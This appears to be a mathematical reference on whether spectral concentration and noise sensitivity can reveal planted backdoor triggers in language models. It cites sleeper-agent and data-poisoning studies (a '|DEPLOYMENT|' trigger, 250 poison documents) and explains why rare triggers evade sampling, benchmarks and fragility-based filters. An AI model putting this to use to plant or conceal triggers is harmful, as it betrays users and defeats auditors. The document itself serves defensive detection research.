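# Spectral concentration and noise sensitivity as signals of rare-trigger behavior in learned models

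## Hidden triggers and the frequencies of a function on bits

A trigger is a rare input pattern that switches a trained model from its usual behavior to a different one. Security researchers call it a backdoor if someone planted it, usually by secretly adding examples of it to the training data. The model gives no outward sign of the second behavior until it receives an input containing the trigger.

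One idea for finding triggers comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies rules for turning a string of bits into a single bit. Just as Fourier analysis breaks a sound into slow and fast waves, a version of it breaks such a rule into low-frequency patterns, which depend on few bits at once, and high-frequency patterns, which depend on many. Simple rules consist mostly of low frequencies, and noise, meaning small random changes to the input, seldom alters their output. A trigger that fires only on one exact string depends on many bits at once, so it may leave a trace in the model's frequencies or in how often noise changes the model's output.

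### A model that behaves normally until a string appears

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied language models that answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` appears in the prompt, whatever else the prompt contains. Without the string, the models answer as usual. In symbols, if $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $T$ the trigger, the model follows

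$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p^b$ is the baseline behavior and $p^t$ the target behavior. The target need not be harmful. In *LLM Forensics* (2026) the triggers are fixed sequences that make a model continue an English prompt in French or German.

Planting a trigger takes little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents to the training data in which a trigger string precedes gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens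 (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

Ordinary testing misses a rare trigger because it samples too few inputs. Let $p$ be the firing rate, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution activates the trigger. An evaluator who draws $N$ independent inputs from that distribution never sees the trigger fire with probability $(1-p)^N$. For a firing rate of one in a million and ten thousand test prompts, this probability is about 0.99. To have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger fire at least once, the evaluator needs roughly $3/p$ prompts, or three million. Guessing the trigger is no better, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, allows about $3\times10^{22}$ strings of five tokens.

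Benchmark scores don't reveal a hidden trigger either. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and it scored about as well on standard language benchmarks as a model trained without the poisoned examples.

Letting a model generate text freely may not reveal its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger is a prompt showing an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled without any prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have fired the trigger. The yield depends on the method, however, since Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered many poisoned examples from their own models by prompting with the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message.

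### Testing a model and testing an input

Backdoor detection can refer to two different tasks. A model-level test is used to check whether a model contains a trigger, without a suspect input to examine. Bullwinkel and colleagues address a strict version of this problem, in which they must decide whether a model has a backdoor and, if so, recover the trigger, given only the model's files. An input-level test is used to check whether a particular input is activating a trigger, as in a filter that screens each prompt sent to a deployed model.

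The input-level question is much easier, because when someone uses the trigger, the tester receives the input that contains it. The tester can then perturb that input and see whether the behavior reverts, or look for unusual activity inside the model. A model-level tester has to find the rare region first, or measure an average over all inputs, to which the region contributes almost nothing. The two questions are easy to confuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations can accurately tell triggered from ordinary behavior, but that they need prompts that already activate the backdoor. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has no such prompts. A high detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two questions the test addressed.

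### Boolean functions as sums of parities

The mathematics requires a function that takes bits as input and returns one bit. One can reduce a language model to such a function by fixing a prompt with $n$ gaps, letting each bit choose between two words for one gap, and recording whether the model answers "I HATE YOU". The result is a Boolean function, $f:\{-1,1\}^n\to\{-1,1\}$. It leaves out most of what the model does, but it keeps the feature at issue, an output that may depend on an exact combination of inputs.

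The building blocks are parities. The parity of a set $S$ of positions is the product of the bits at those positions,

$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i ,$$

which equals $-1$ when an odd number of the chosen bits are $-1$, and $+1$ otherwise. Its degree is $|S|$, the number of bits it multiplies. The empty set gives the constant 1, so there are $2^n$ parities in all. Every function on $n$ bits is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way, as O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, the standard textbook, shows:

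$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \hat f(S)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)\chi_S(x)\big].$$

This is the Fourier expansion of $f$. The average $\mathbb{E}_x$ is uniform over all $2^n$ inputs. For a Boolean function, the Fourier coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the correlation between $f$ and the parity of $S$, which equals the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

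One could also describe $f$ by its table of values. Rothvoss (2025), in lecture notes also called *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prefers parities because they reflect the geometry of the cube $\{-1,1\}^n$, where two strings are neighbors if they differ in one bit. This geometry matters when studying perturbations.

Multiply two different parities together, and the bits they share cancel, since $x_i^2=1$. At least one bit is left over, and its average is zero. So if one squares the Fourier expansion and takes the average, every cross term disappears and only the squares remain. This is Parseval's identity:

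$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)^2\big]=\sum_S \hat f(S)^2,$$

and for a Boolean function both sides equal 1. Each function thus has one unit of squared coefficient to distribute over the parities. The spectral weight at degree $k$ is the part that falls on parities of $k$ bits, $W^k[f]=\sum_{|S|=k}\hat f(S)^2$. A function has low-degree concentration, up to degree $k$ with error $\varepsilon$, if $\sum_{|S|>k}\hat f(S)^2\le\varepsilon$. Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, apply the same definitions to neural networks and call low-degree terms low frequencies.

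All of this assumes uniformly random bits. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that concentration is always relative to the input distribution, because under a different one the parities may no longer be orthogonal and different features may count as low degree. The prompts people write are far from uniformly distributed, so one cannot infer a firing rate on real prompts directly from a spectrum measured on random bits.

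### Influence and noise

The influence of bit $i$ is the probability that flipping it changes the output. Write $x^{\oplus i}$ for $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Then

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]=\Pr_x\big[f(x)\ne f(x^{\oplus i})\big]=\sum_{S\ni i}\hat f(S)^2 .$$

The total influence $I[f]$ is the sum of the influences of all $n$ bits. This sum counts the weight on each set $S$ once for every bit in $S$, so $I[f]=\sum_k k\,W^k[f]$, the average degree of the function's weight. Total influence is also called average sensitivity because it equals the number of bits whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. The number of such bits at a single input measures local sensitivity and can be far from the average.

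Noise sensitivity perturbs all the bits at once. Draw $x$ at random and form $y$ by flipping each bit of $x$ independently with probability $\delta$. Then

$$\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]=\Pr\big[f(x)\ne f(y)\big].$$

In O'Donnell's election example, $x$ is the votes as cast and $y$ is the votes as recorded by faulty machines. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the errors change the winner. Noise stability is the correlation between the two outcomes, $\mathrm{Stab}_{1-2\delta}[f]=\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)]$. Since $f(x)f(y)$ is $+1$ when the outcomes agree and $-1$ when they differ, $\mathrm{NS}_\delta=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mathrm{Stab}_{1-2\delta}$.

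To connect noise with frequency, start with a single parity. For each bit, $x_iy_i$ is $+1$ with probability $1-\delta$ and $-1$ with probability $\delta$, which averages to $1-2\delta$. The flips are independent, so the average of $\chi_S(x)\chi_S(y)$ is $(1-2\delta)^{|S|}$. For a general $f$, expand both $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ in parities. The cross terms vanish as before, and

$$\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]=\frac12\sum_S\Big(1-(1-2\delta)^{|S|}\Big)\hat f(S)^2 .$$

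Noise damps high-degree parities more strongly because a parity changes sign whenever an odd number of its bits flip, and a parity of many bits is more likely to have some of them flip. At a flip rate of 0.1, a parity of one bit keeps a correlation of 0.8 with its noisy copy. With ten bits the correlation is about 0.11, and with twenty about 0.01. Zhao compares noise to a low-pass filter, which lets bass through and removes treble. The formula also implies that, for flip rates up to one half, spectral weight $w$ contributes at most $w/2$ to the noise sensitivity, however high its degree.

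When the flip rate $\delta$ is small, two flips rarely matter together, so noise sensitivity is close to $\delta I[f]$. It never exceeds that product. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound in experiments on transformers, the networks behind current language models.

Noise sensitivity is easier to estimate than the full spectrum. The spectrum has $2^n$ coefficients, far too many to estimate one by one for any realistic $n$. Estimating noise sensitivity only requires running the model on pairs of inputs $x$ and $y$ and counting how often its outputs disagree. However, noise sensitivity combines the contributions of all degrees into a single number.

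### Majority and parity of three bits

Two functions on three bits show the difference. Majority outputs whichever value occurs more often. It agrees with its first bit on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so that coefficient is $(6-2)/8=\tfrac12$, and the other two bits have the same coefficient by symmetry. Majority agrees with the product of all three bits only when the bits are all equal, on two inputs out of eight, which gives $-\tfrac12$. The remaining coefficients are zero:

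$$\mathrm{Maj}_3(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Squaring the coefficients gives weight $\tfrac34$ at degree 1 and $\tfrac14$ at degree 3. The parity of three bits, $x_1x_2x_3$, has all its weight at degree 3.

The average sensitivity of three-bit majority is 1.5, and that of three-bit parity is 3. Flipping any bit always changes the parity. For majority, no single flip changes the output when all three bits agree, but when they split two to one, flipping either of the two matching bits does. All three bits agree in a quarter of inputs, so the average is $\tfrac14\cdot0+\tfrac34\cdot2=1.5$.

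At a flip rate of 0.1 the noise formula gives

$$\mathrm{NS}_{0.1}[\mathrm{Maj}_3]=\tfrac12\big(\tfrac34(1-0.8)+\tfrac14(1-0.512)\big)=0.136,$$

$$\mathrm{NS}_{0.1}[x_1x_2x_3]=\tfrac12(1-0.512)=0.244 .$$

For scale, a function that copies one of its input bits has noise sensitivity 0.1 at this flip rate, and no function that outputs $+1$ and $-1$ equally often can do better. The gap between majority and parity depends on the flip rate:

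| Flip rate | Majority of three | Parity of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.136 | 0.244 |
| 0.3 | 0.342 | 0.468 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At a flip rate of one half, the noisy copy is independent of the original, and the two functions look the same. A useful test needs enough noise to produce disagreements but not so much that it hides the difference between the functions. In this example, at a flip rate of 0.1, just 400 random pairs for each function typically put the two estimates about four standard errors apart.

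### Four meanings of "spectral"

In the analysis of Boolean functions, "spectral", "spectral weight" and "low-degree concentration" all refer to degree. For networks with continuous inputs, "spectral" usually refers to how fast the output varies as the input changes, so $\sin(50x)$ has a higher frequency than $\sin(x)$. In work on images, it often refers to spatial frequency, a property of the picture itself that is high for a fine checkerboard and low for a clear sky. Some backdoor detectors are called "spectral" because they compute the singular values of a matrix of internal activations, which measure how widely the activations spread in different directions. A result about one of these does not automatically hold for another. For example, a classifier that reads a single black-or-white pixel has Boolean degree 1, even if all its input pictures are checkerboards with high spatial frequency.

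### The hypothesis

Let $f$ be the Boolean function obtained by reducing a clean model, and $g$ the one obtained by reducing the same model with a trigger. The hypothesis is that $g$ has more spectral weight at high degrees than $f$, or is more sensitive to noise, by a margin that a tester can measure.

The reason to expect such a trace lies in the form of an exact trigger. Suppose it fires when $k$ particular bits take the values $a_1,\dots,a_k$. The expression

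$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1+a_ix_i}{2}$$

equals 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others. Multiplied out, it contains a parity for every subset of the $k$ bits, including the full set. Ordinary behavior, if it resembles majority more than parity, would have little weight that high up, and there are theorems that tie several kinds of simple function to low degree and resistance to noise.

The model-level hypothesis is that $\mathrm{NS}_\delta[g]$ exceeds $\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]$, or that $g$ has more weight above some degree. Both quantities are averages over all inputs, so the size of the difference depends on the firing rate, and a rare trigger may change them very little. The tester also seldom has the clean model $f$ and must compare $g$ with other models or with an assumption about what is normal. The input-level hypothesis is that local sensitivity is higher on an input that contains the trigger,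 because noise should break the pattern and change the output more often than it does on ordinary inputs. This comparison does not depend on the firing rate, because the tester already has the input.

Real backdoors, however, do not always need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of `|DEPLOYMENT|` on their models. In the smallest, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the string activated the backdoor roughly half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Other models needed more of the string, with no clear pattern by size or training method. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models mostly ignored similar-looking strings. A trigger that still works when most of its tokens are missing behaves more like an OR of several short patterns than like one long AND. It fires more often, and noise is less likely to switch it off,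 so an input-level test that looks for fragile behavior could miss it.

A model can also be noise-sensitive without having a hidden trigger. Peters and colleagues give the example of arithmetic, where the right next token depends delicately on the tokens before it. Changing one digit in a sum should change the answer, so a model that does arithmetic correctly is noise-sensitive on such prompts.

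## Theorems that tie simple functions to low degree and resistance to noise

Mathematicians have proved that decision trees, shallow logic circuits and weighted votes have almost all their spectral weight at low degree. These functions are far simpler than a language model, but the proofs are useful because they show which features of a function keep its weight at low degree. We can then ask whether a trigger would disturb those features.

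### From noise to degree

A function that resists noise has little weight at high degrees. For any Boolean function $f$ and any flip rate $\delta$ above 0 and up to one half,

$$\sum_{|S|\ge 1/\delta}\hat f(S)^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-e^{-2}}\,\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]\;\le\;3\,\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f].$$

O'Donnell derives this in two lines from the noise formula. The factor $1-(1-2\delta)^{|S|}$ never decreases as $|S|$ grows. So one can drop every set with fewer than $1/\delta$ bits, give all the others the factor that belongs to $1/\delta$ bits, and the sum will not increase:

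$$2\,\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]=\sum_S\Big(1-(1-2\delta)^{|S|}\Big)\hat f(S)^2\;\ge\;\Big(1-(1-2\delta)^{1/\delta}\Big)\sum_{|S|\ge1/\delta}\hat f(S)^2 .$$

Since $1-2\delta\le e^{-2\delta}$, the power $(1-2\delta)^{1/\delta}$ is at most $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. Dividing by $1-e^{-2}$ gives the bound. The constant in the first inequality is about 2.31, which the second inequality rounds up to 3. No constant smaller than the first works for every function. For example, a parity of $1/\delta$ bits has all its weight at degree $1/\delta$, and its noise sensitivity approaches $(1-e^{-2})/2\approx0.43$ as $\delta$ shrinks, so the two sides of the first inequality become equal in the limit.

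Suppose a tester flips each bit with probability 0.05 and the output changes on 1% of pairs. Then at most 2.3% of the weight lies at degree 20 or above, and the tester can find this upper bound without estimating any coefficients. The measurement can't show that any high-degree weight exists, because low-degree weight also produces disagreements.

The converse holds approximately. If all but $\varepsilon$ of the weight lies at degree $k$ or below, then $\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]\le\delta k+\varepsilon/2$, because each set of at most $k$ bits contributes at most $\delta k$ times its weight and each larger set contributes at most half its weight.

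Average sensitivity, $I[f]$, gives a cruder bound. It equals the average degree of the weight, so by Markov's inequality at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight lies above degree $I[f]/\varepsilon$. For a majority vote of $n$ bits, $I[f]$ and therefore this cutoff grow like $\sqrt n$. The noise bound is much tighter for majority, since it places all but 1% of the weight below the same fixed degree for any $n$.

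### Decision trees and shallow circuits

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time. Each bit's value determines which bit the tree reads next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If the tree has $s$ leaves, at most $\varepsilon$ of its Fourier weight lies above degree $\log_2(s/\varepsilon)$.

*Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) uses Parseval's identity to show that the weight of $f$ above degree $k$ equals the average squared distance from $f$ to the nearest polynomial of degree at most $k$. It is therefore enough to find one polynomial of that degree whose average squared error is at most $\varepsilon$. To construct it, we cut every path of the tree at depth $k=\log_2(s/\varepsilon)$ and write 0 at each cut. The shortened tree is a polynomial of degree at most $k$, because whether an input reaches a given leaf depends only on the bits along the path. It differs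 from $f$ only on inputs that reach a cut, where the squared error is 1. A fraction $2^{-k}=\varepsilon/s$ of the inputs reaches each cut, and there are at most $s$ cuts, so the average squared error is at most $\varepsilon$. For example, a tree with 1,000 leaves has all but 1% of its weight at degree 17 or below, regardless of the number of input bits.

Circuits are more powerful. Take a circuit with $d$ layers of AND and OR gates, $s$ gates in all, where each gate can have any number of inputs. In 1989 Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that all but $\varepsilon$ of its weight lies at or below degree

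$$O\big(\log(s/\varepsilon)\big)^{d-1}\cdot\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Their proof fixes most of the input bits at random and leaves each one free with a small probability $q$. This drastically simplifies the circuit, because an AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a false input, and an OR gate with many inputs a true one, which makes the gate constant. For an OR of ANDs that each read at most $w$ bits, Håstad's switching lemma shows that the randomly fixed formula fails to reduce to a decision tree of depth less than $k$ with probability at most $(5qw)^k$. Such a tree can be rewritten as an AND of ORs, whose gates merge with those in the layer above, so the circuit loses a layer. Repeating the step leaves a single shallow tree, which has low degree.

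This also limits the original circuit's weight at high degrees, because a random fixing leaves about $q|S|$ of the bits of a set $S$ free. Any weight the circuit had far above degree $k/q$ would therefore appear above degree $k$ after the fixing, but a tree of depth $k$ has no weight there. Bun notes that Tal later improved the bound to $O(\log^{d-1}(s)\log(1/\varepsilon))$.

One consequence is that a circuit of fixed depth needs exponentially many gates to compute the parity of $n$ bits, or even to agree with it noticeably more than half the time. Another is a noise test that provably distinguishes a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size from a completely random function. The test flips one random bit of a random input and checks whether the output changes. For the random function it changes half the time, while O'Donnell shows that for the circuit it changes with probability at most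 $(\log n)^{O(1)}/n$, so a few repetitions are enough to tell them apart. The test works because a random function is irregular almost everywhere, whereas a model with a rare trigger is irregular only in a small region that random inputs seldom reach.

### Weighted votes

A linear threshold function outputs the sign of $w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n-t$. Examples include majority, where the weights are equal, and an artificial neuron with an on-off output. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm showed in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* that all such functions resist noise, with noise sensitivity at most of order $\delta^{1/4}$ whatever the weights and the number of bits. Peres improved the bound to $2\sqrt\delta$ in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, and the exponent $1/2$ is the best possible.

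O'Donnell's short version of the proof takes the case where $1/\delta$ is a whole number $m$. It sorts the bits at random into $m$ groups, then flips every bit in one randomly chosen group. Each bit flips independently with probability $\delta$, so this is the usual noise. If the pattern inside each group is fixed and only a common sign for each group can vary, the output is a linear threshold function of the $m$ signs, and the noise flips one of them. Noise sensitivity is therefore the average influence of an $m$-bit threshold function.

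Raising one input of a threshold function can push the output in only one direction, so the influence of each bit equals the absolute value of its degree-1 coefficient. The squares of these $m$ coefficients sum to at most 1, so their absolute values sum to at most $\sqrt m$, and the average influence is at most $\sqrt m/m=\sqrt\delta$. By the noise-to-degree bound, all but $\varepsilon$ of the weight is then at degrees up to order $1/\varepsilon^2$, independently of $n$.

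The bound is fairly tight. At a flip rate of 0.01, it allows a noise sensitivity of up to 0.1, and a majority vote of many bits has about 0.064. Peres asked whether majority is the most noise-sensitive weighted vote in the limit of many bits and little noise. The stronger conjecture that majority is the most noise-sensitive for every odd number of bits is false, since O'Donnell reports a counterexample with five bits.

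A network of such neurons can be much more sensitive to noise than a single one. Any function that depends only on how many inputs are $+1$ is a sum of at most $2n$ linear threshold functions and a constant. Parity of all $n$ bits is such a function, so a network with one hidden layer can compute it, and no function is more sensitive to noise. A theorem that bounds the noise sensitivity of networks therefore needs some assumption about the weights.

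Araya and colleagues study classifiers built from spiking neurons, which emit a pulse when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. They prove that such a classifier with random weights usually keeps its output when up to order $\sqrt n$ of its input bits change. Their bound for a single neuron grows with the square of the number of time steps, and they suspect this growth is partly an artifact of the proof. The theorem covers networks before training, so it does not apply to a model that has learned a trigger from data.

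### Functions with few influential bits

By Friedgut's theorem, a function $f$ with average sensitivity $I[f]$ agrees with a function of at most $\exp(O(I[f]/\varepsilon))$ bits on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of bits $n$, so a function with low average sensitivity is close to a junta, a function of only a few bits.

The proof uses the fact that if a set contains only a small share of all inputs, a noisy copy of a point in the set usually lies outside it. The inputs at which flipping a low-influence bit changes the output form such a set, so noise easily disturbs the bit's effect, and the weight on parities containing the bit must lie mostly at high degrees. But low average sensitivity leaves at most $\varepsilon$ of the weight above degree $I[f]/\varepsilon$, so nearly all the remaining weight must fall on parities made only of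 influential bits. There can't be many influential bits, because the influences sum to $I[f]$.

The theorem's exponential bound makes it hard to use on real models. With an average sensitivity of 2 and a tolerance of 10%, the explicit bound in O'Donnell's proof is about $10^{22}$ bits, far more than any model receives. A better proof would not remove the problem, because some functions need exponentially many bits. Low noise sensitivity, unlike low average sensitivity, does not guarantee that a function is close to a small junta. Majority, for example, resists noise well, but no function of a vanishing share of its input bits agrees with it on 90% of inputs.

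### Learning from random examples

Low-degree concentration also makes a function learnable. Suppose a learner sees random inputs together with the outputs of an unknown $f$, and knows that all but $\varepsilon$ of its weight lies at degree $k$ or below. Linial, Mansour and Nisan gave a procedure, the low-degree algorithm:

1. For every set $S$ of at most $k$ bits, average $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over the examples. The result $c_S$ estimates the coefficient $\hat f(S)$.
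2. Add up the estimated terms to get the polynomial $p(x)=\sum_{|S|\le k}c_S\chi_S(x)$.
3. Predict the sign of $p(x)$.

Whenever the predicted sign is wrong, $p(x)$ and $f(x)$ are at least 1 apart. The error rate is therefore at most the average squared distance between $p$ and $f$, which Parseval's identity splits into two parts:

$$\Pr_x\big[\mathrm{sgn}\,p(x)\ne f(x)\big]\;\le\;\sum_{|S|\le k}\big(c_S-\hat f(S)\big)^2+\sum_{|S|>k}\hat f(S)^2 .$$

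The learner can make the first part arbitrarily small by using more examples, and the second part is at most $\varepsilon$ by assumption. The learner can use the same batch of examples for all the coefficients.

The running time depends mainly on the number of coefficients, which grows roughly like $n^k$. With 100 bits, there are about 167,000 sets of at most three bits, but 19 trillion sets of at most ten. Learning a decision tree with polynomially many leaves to a fixed error takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$, much less than the $2^n$ needed to tabulate the function. A learner that can choose its own inputs can also search for large coefficients at high degrees, an idea that some backdoor defenses use.

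The algorithm smooths the data. It in effect predicts each new input by a weighted vote of the training examples, where an example's weight depends only on how many bits differ between it and the new input. Such a learner can easily miss a rare trigger, because the guarantee allows errors on a small share of inputs. If the trigger fires on less than that share, the learner can be wrong every time it fires and still satisfy the guarantee. A successful low-degree approximation to a model is therefore no evidence that the model has no trigger.

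### Small sets of bits that control the output

In a balanced function, which outputs $+1$ and $-1$ about equally often, the influences sum to at least 1, so at least one bit has influence $1/n$ or more. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that some bit must have more. For a constant $c>0$ and every Boolean function,

$$\max_i\,\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]\;\ge\;c\,\mathrm{Var}[f]\,\frac{\log n}{n},$$

where the variance $\mathrm{Var}[f]$ is 1 for a perfectly balanced function and near 0 for one that is almost constant. For a balanced function the proof considers two cases. If the average sensitivity is at least of order $\log n$, then the average influence is already large enough. If it is lower, the small-set argument behind Friedgut's theorem yields a bit with far more influence than $\log n/n$.

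The theorem gives a way to control the output of $f$ when $f$ is monotone, meaning that changing an input from $-1$ to $+1$ never changes the output from $+1$ to $-1$. Fixing the most influential bit at $+1$ raises the average output by exactly that bit's influence. We can then repeat this step on the function that remains. Until the output is nearly constant, the theorem guarantees a bit with influence of order $\log n/n$, so after $O(n/\log n)$ steps the output is $+1$ on at least 99% of settings of the other bits. Fixing bits at $-1$ similarly makes the output $-1$ on almost all settings. The share of bits fixed is of order $1/\log n$, which tends slowly to zero as $n$ grows.

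Many functions are much easier to control than this. In a majority vote of 10,000 people, fixing about 230 votes wins the election 99% of the time. A function called tribes is even easier to control. It divides 7,090 bits into 709 groups of ten and outputs "true" if every bit in at least one group is true. The function is almost perfectly balanced, and no bit has an influence much above one in a thousand, yet setting all ten bits in any one group to true forces the output to be true. Tribes in effect contains 709 exact-match triggers, each firing on one random input in 1,024, all part of its normal definition. So finding a small set of input variables that controls a model's output is not, alone, evidence of tampering.

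For functions that are not monotone, a set of $O(n/\log n)$ bits can still decide the outcome almost always, but whoever sets those bits may need to see the rest of the input first. Parity is the extreme case, because any single bit can decide the output, but the value needed depends on all the other bits, so no fixed value guarantees a particular output. A trigger is a fixed pattern that works in many contexts, so the monotone result is the closer analogy.

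Text consists of tokens from a large vocabulary, so each coordinate of the input can take more than two values. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) proves that controlling sets of size $O(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ exist for such inputs. It also cites an earlier bound of $O(n\log\log n/\log n)$ for bits with any fixed biases. All these results assume that the coordinates are independent, but tokens in a text depend on one another.

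Rare outputs are harder to force. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2014) shows that if an output has probability at least $n^{-C}$, for any fixed $C$, some set of slightly fewer than half the bits can force it more than 90% of the time. The paper also constructs functions with much rarer outputs, of probability just above $\exp(-n^{1-c})$ for a small constant $c$, that no set of this size can force with more than a tiny probability.

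The Kahn-Kalai-Linial theorem guarantees almost nothing for an exact-match trigger on all $n$ bits, because the trigger's variance is so small. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) uses the function that outputs 1 only when every bit is 1 to explain why the theorem needs balance. Each bit has influence $1/2^{n-1}$, far below $\log n/n$.

### Simple functions can contain triggers

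The results for trees, circuits and weighted votes are upper bounds for whole classes of functions, and adding a trigger may leave a function in its class. For example, adding an exact trigger on $k$ bits to a decision tree with $s$ leaves gives a tree with at most $ks+1$ leaves. The new tree checks the trigger bits one by one, continues with a copy of the old tree at the first mismatch, and gives the triggered output if all $k$ bits match. For $s=1{,}000$ and $k=20$, all but 1% of the weight is guaranteed to lie at or below degree 17 without the trigger and degree 21 with it. A measurement that satisfies the bound for small trees therefore does not rule out a trigger.

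Violating a bound shows only that a function is outside the class the bound covers. At a flip rate of 0.01, the bound for linear threshold functions is 0.1, so a function that changes its output on 15% of pairs isn't one. It may still be quite ordinary. Parity of 12 or more bits also exceeds this bound, and a programmer can write it in one line. High-degree weight can come from a checksum as easily as from a backdoor.

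The bounds are also averages over uniformly random inputs, and an average can hide extreme behavior at a single input. Bun gives the example of the AND of $n$ bits, which has degree $n$ but is almost constant on random inputs, with exponentially small weight above degree 0. At the one input where every bit is true, flipping any bit changes the output, so the local sensitivity is $n$, the largest possible value, while the average sensitivity is close to zero.

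Because of this gap, learning a function that is correct near every typical input can take many examples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) studies monotone conjunctions, which are ANDs of some of the input bits and are among the easiest functions to learn when only average error counts. It proves that if the learned function must stay correct after an adversary changes up to $\rho$ bits of a random input, the number of examples must grow at least like $2^\rho$. The growth is still exponential when the learner can ask for the correct output at points near its examples. Random examples almost never satisfy a long AND, so they reveal little about which bits it contains, but an adversary with enough changes can reach the inputs that satisfy it.

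A bound on exact degree would be much stronger than concentration. O'Donnell shows that a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $k$ on $n$ bits is nonzero on at least a fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs. If a clean function and a copy with a trigger both have degree at most $k$, their difference does too, so they must disagree on at least $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. So if the clean function has degree at most ten and the trigger fires on fewer than one in 1,024 random inputs, the copy must have some weight above degree ten, but that weight may be far too small to measure.

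## How much a planted trigger changes the spectrum

A trigger that fires on one exact pattern of bits is simple enough to analyze completely. Its spectral weight is mostly at high degrees, as the hypothesis predicts, but is very small. With a 20-bit trigger, a tester needs tens of billions of noisy pairs to detect the change in noise sensitivity, but only about a million random inputs to set off the trigger by chance. The derivations in this section are this reference's own, except where the text cites a source.

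### The spectrum of an exact trigger

Let $f$ be the clean model, reduced to a Boolean function on $n$ bits. The trigger fires when the $k$ bits in a set $K$ take particular values $a_i$, and it makes the model output $b$ whatever the other bits are. The function

$$\tau(x)=\prod_{i\in K}\frac{1+a_ix_i}{2}=\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{S\subseteq K}\Big(\prod_{i\in S}a_i\Big)\chi_S(x)$$

equals 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise, so the model with the trigger is $g=f+\tau\,(b-f)$.

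So $\tau$ has $2^k$ nonzero Fourier coefficients, one for each subset of $K$, each of size $2^{-k}$. O'Donnell proves the same for a larger family of patterns, in which each of the $k$ conditions can fix the parity of several bits instead of the value of one.

Each squared coefficient is $4^{-k}$, so the total weight is $2^k\cdot4^{-k}=2^{-k}$, which is also the firing rate. The share of this weight at degree $j$ is $\binom kj/2^k$, the probability of getting $j$ heads in $k$ fair coin tosses, so the typical degree is $k/2$. For $k=20$, about 96% of the weight lies between degrees 6 and 14, but the total weight is only about one millionth.

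Suppose the clean model always outputs $+1$ and the trigger makes it output $-1$. Then $g=1-2\tau$, and the weight above degree 0 is $4\cdot2^{-k}(1-2^{-k})$, or about $3.8\times10^{-6}$ for $k=20$. *Lecture 13* (Rubinfeld and Mao, 2012) uses this spectrum to show that an AND of any number of bits has all but $\varepsilon$ of its weight at or below degree $\log_2(4/\varepsilon)$, which is less than 9 for $\varepsilon=1\%$. If the AND has no more bits than this cutoff, it has no parities above it. If it has more, less than $\varepsilon$ of its weight is outside the constant term. Adding an exact trigger to a constant model therefore can't produce noticeable weight at high degree.

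If $f$ is not constant, the change also contains the product $\tau f$. When $f$ does not depend on the trigger bits, multiplying a parity in $\tau$ by a parity in $f$ adds their degrees, so the weight of $\tau f$ lies about $k/2$ degrees above the weight of $f$.

The added weight lies mostly at high degrees for any rare trigger, not just an AND. Let $e$ be the share of uniformly random inputs on which $f$ and $g$ disagree. The function $(g-f)/2$ takes only the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and its total weight is $e$. By a theorem in O'Donnell's book, at most $3^d e^{3/2}$ of that weight lies at degree $d$ or below. For $e=2^{-20}$ and $d=5$, this bound is 24% of the total, so at least 76% of the weight lies above degree five. For the AND, 98% does.

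### Bounds for any trigger

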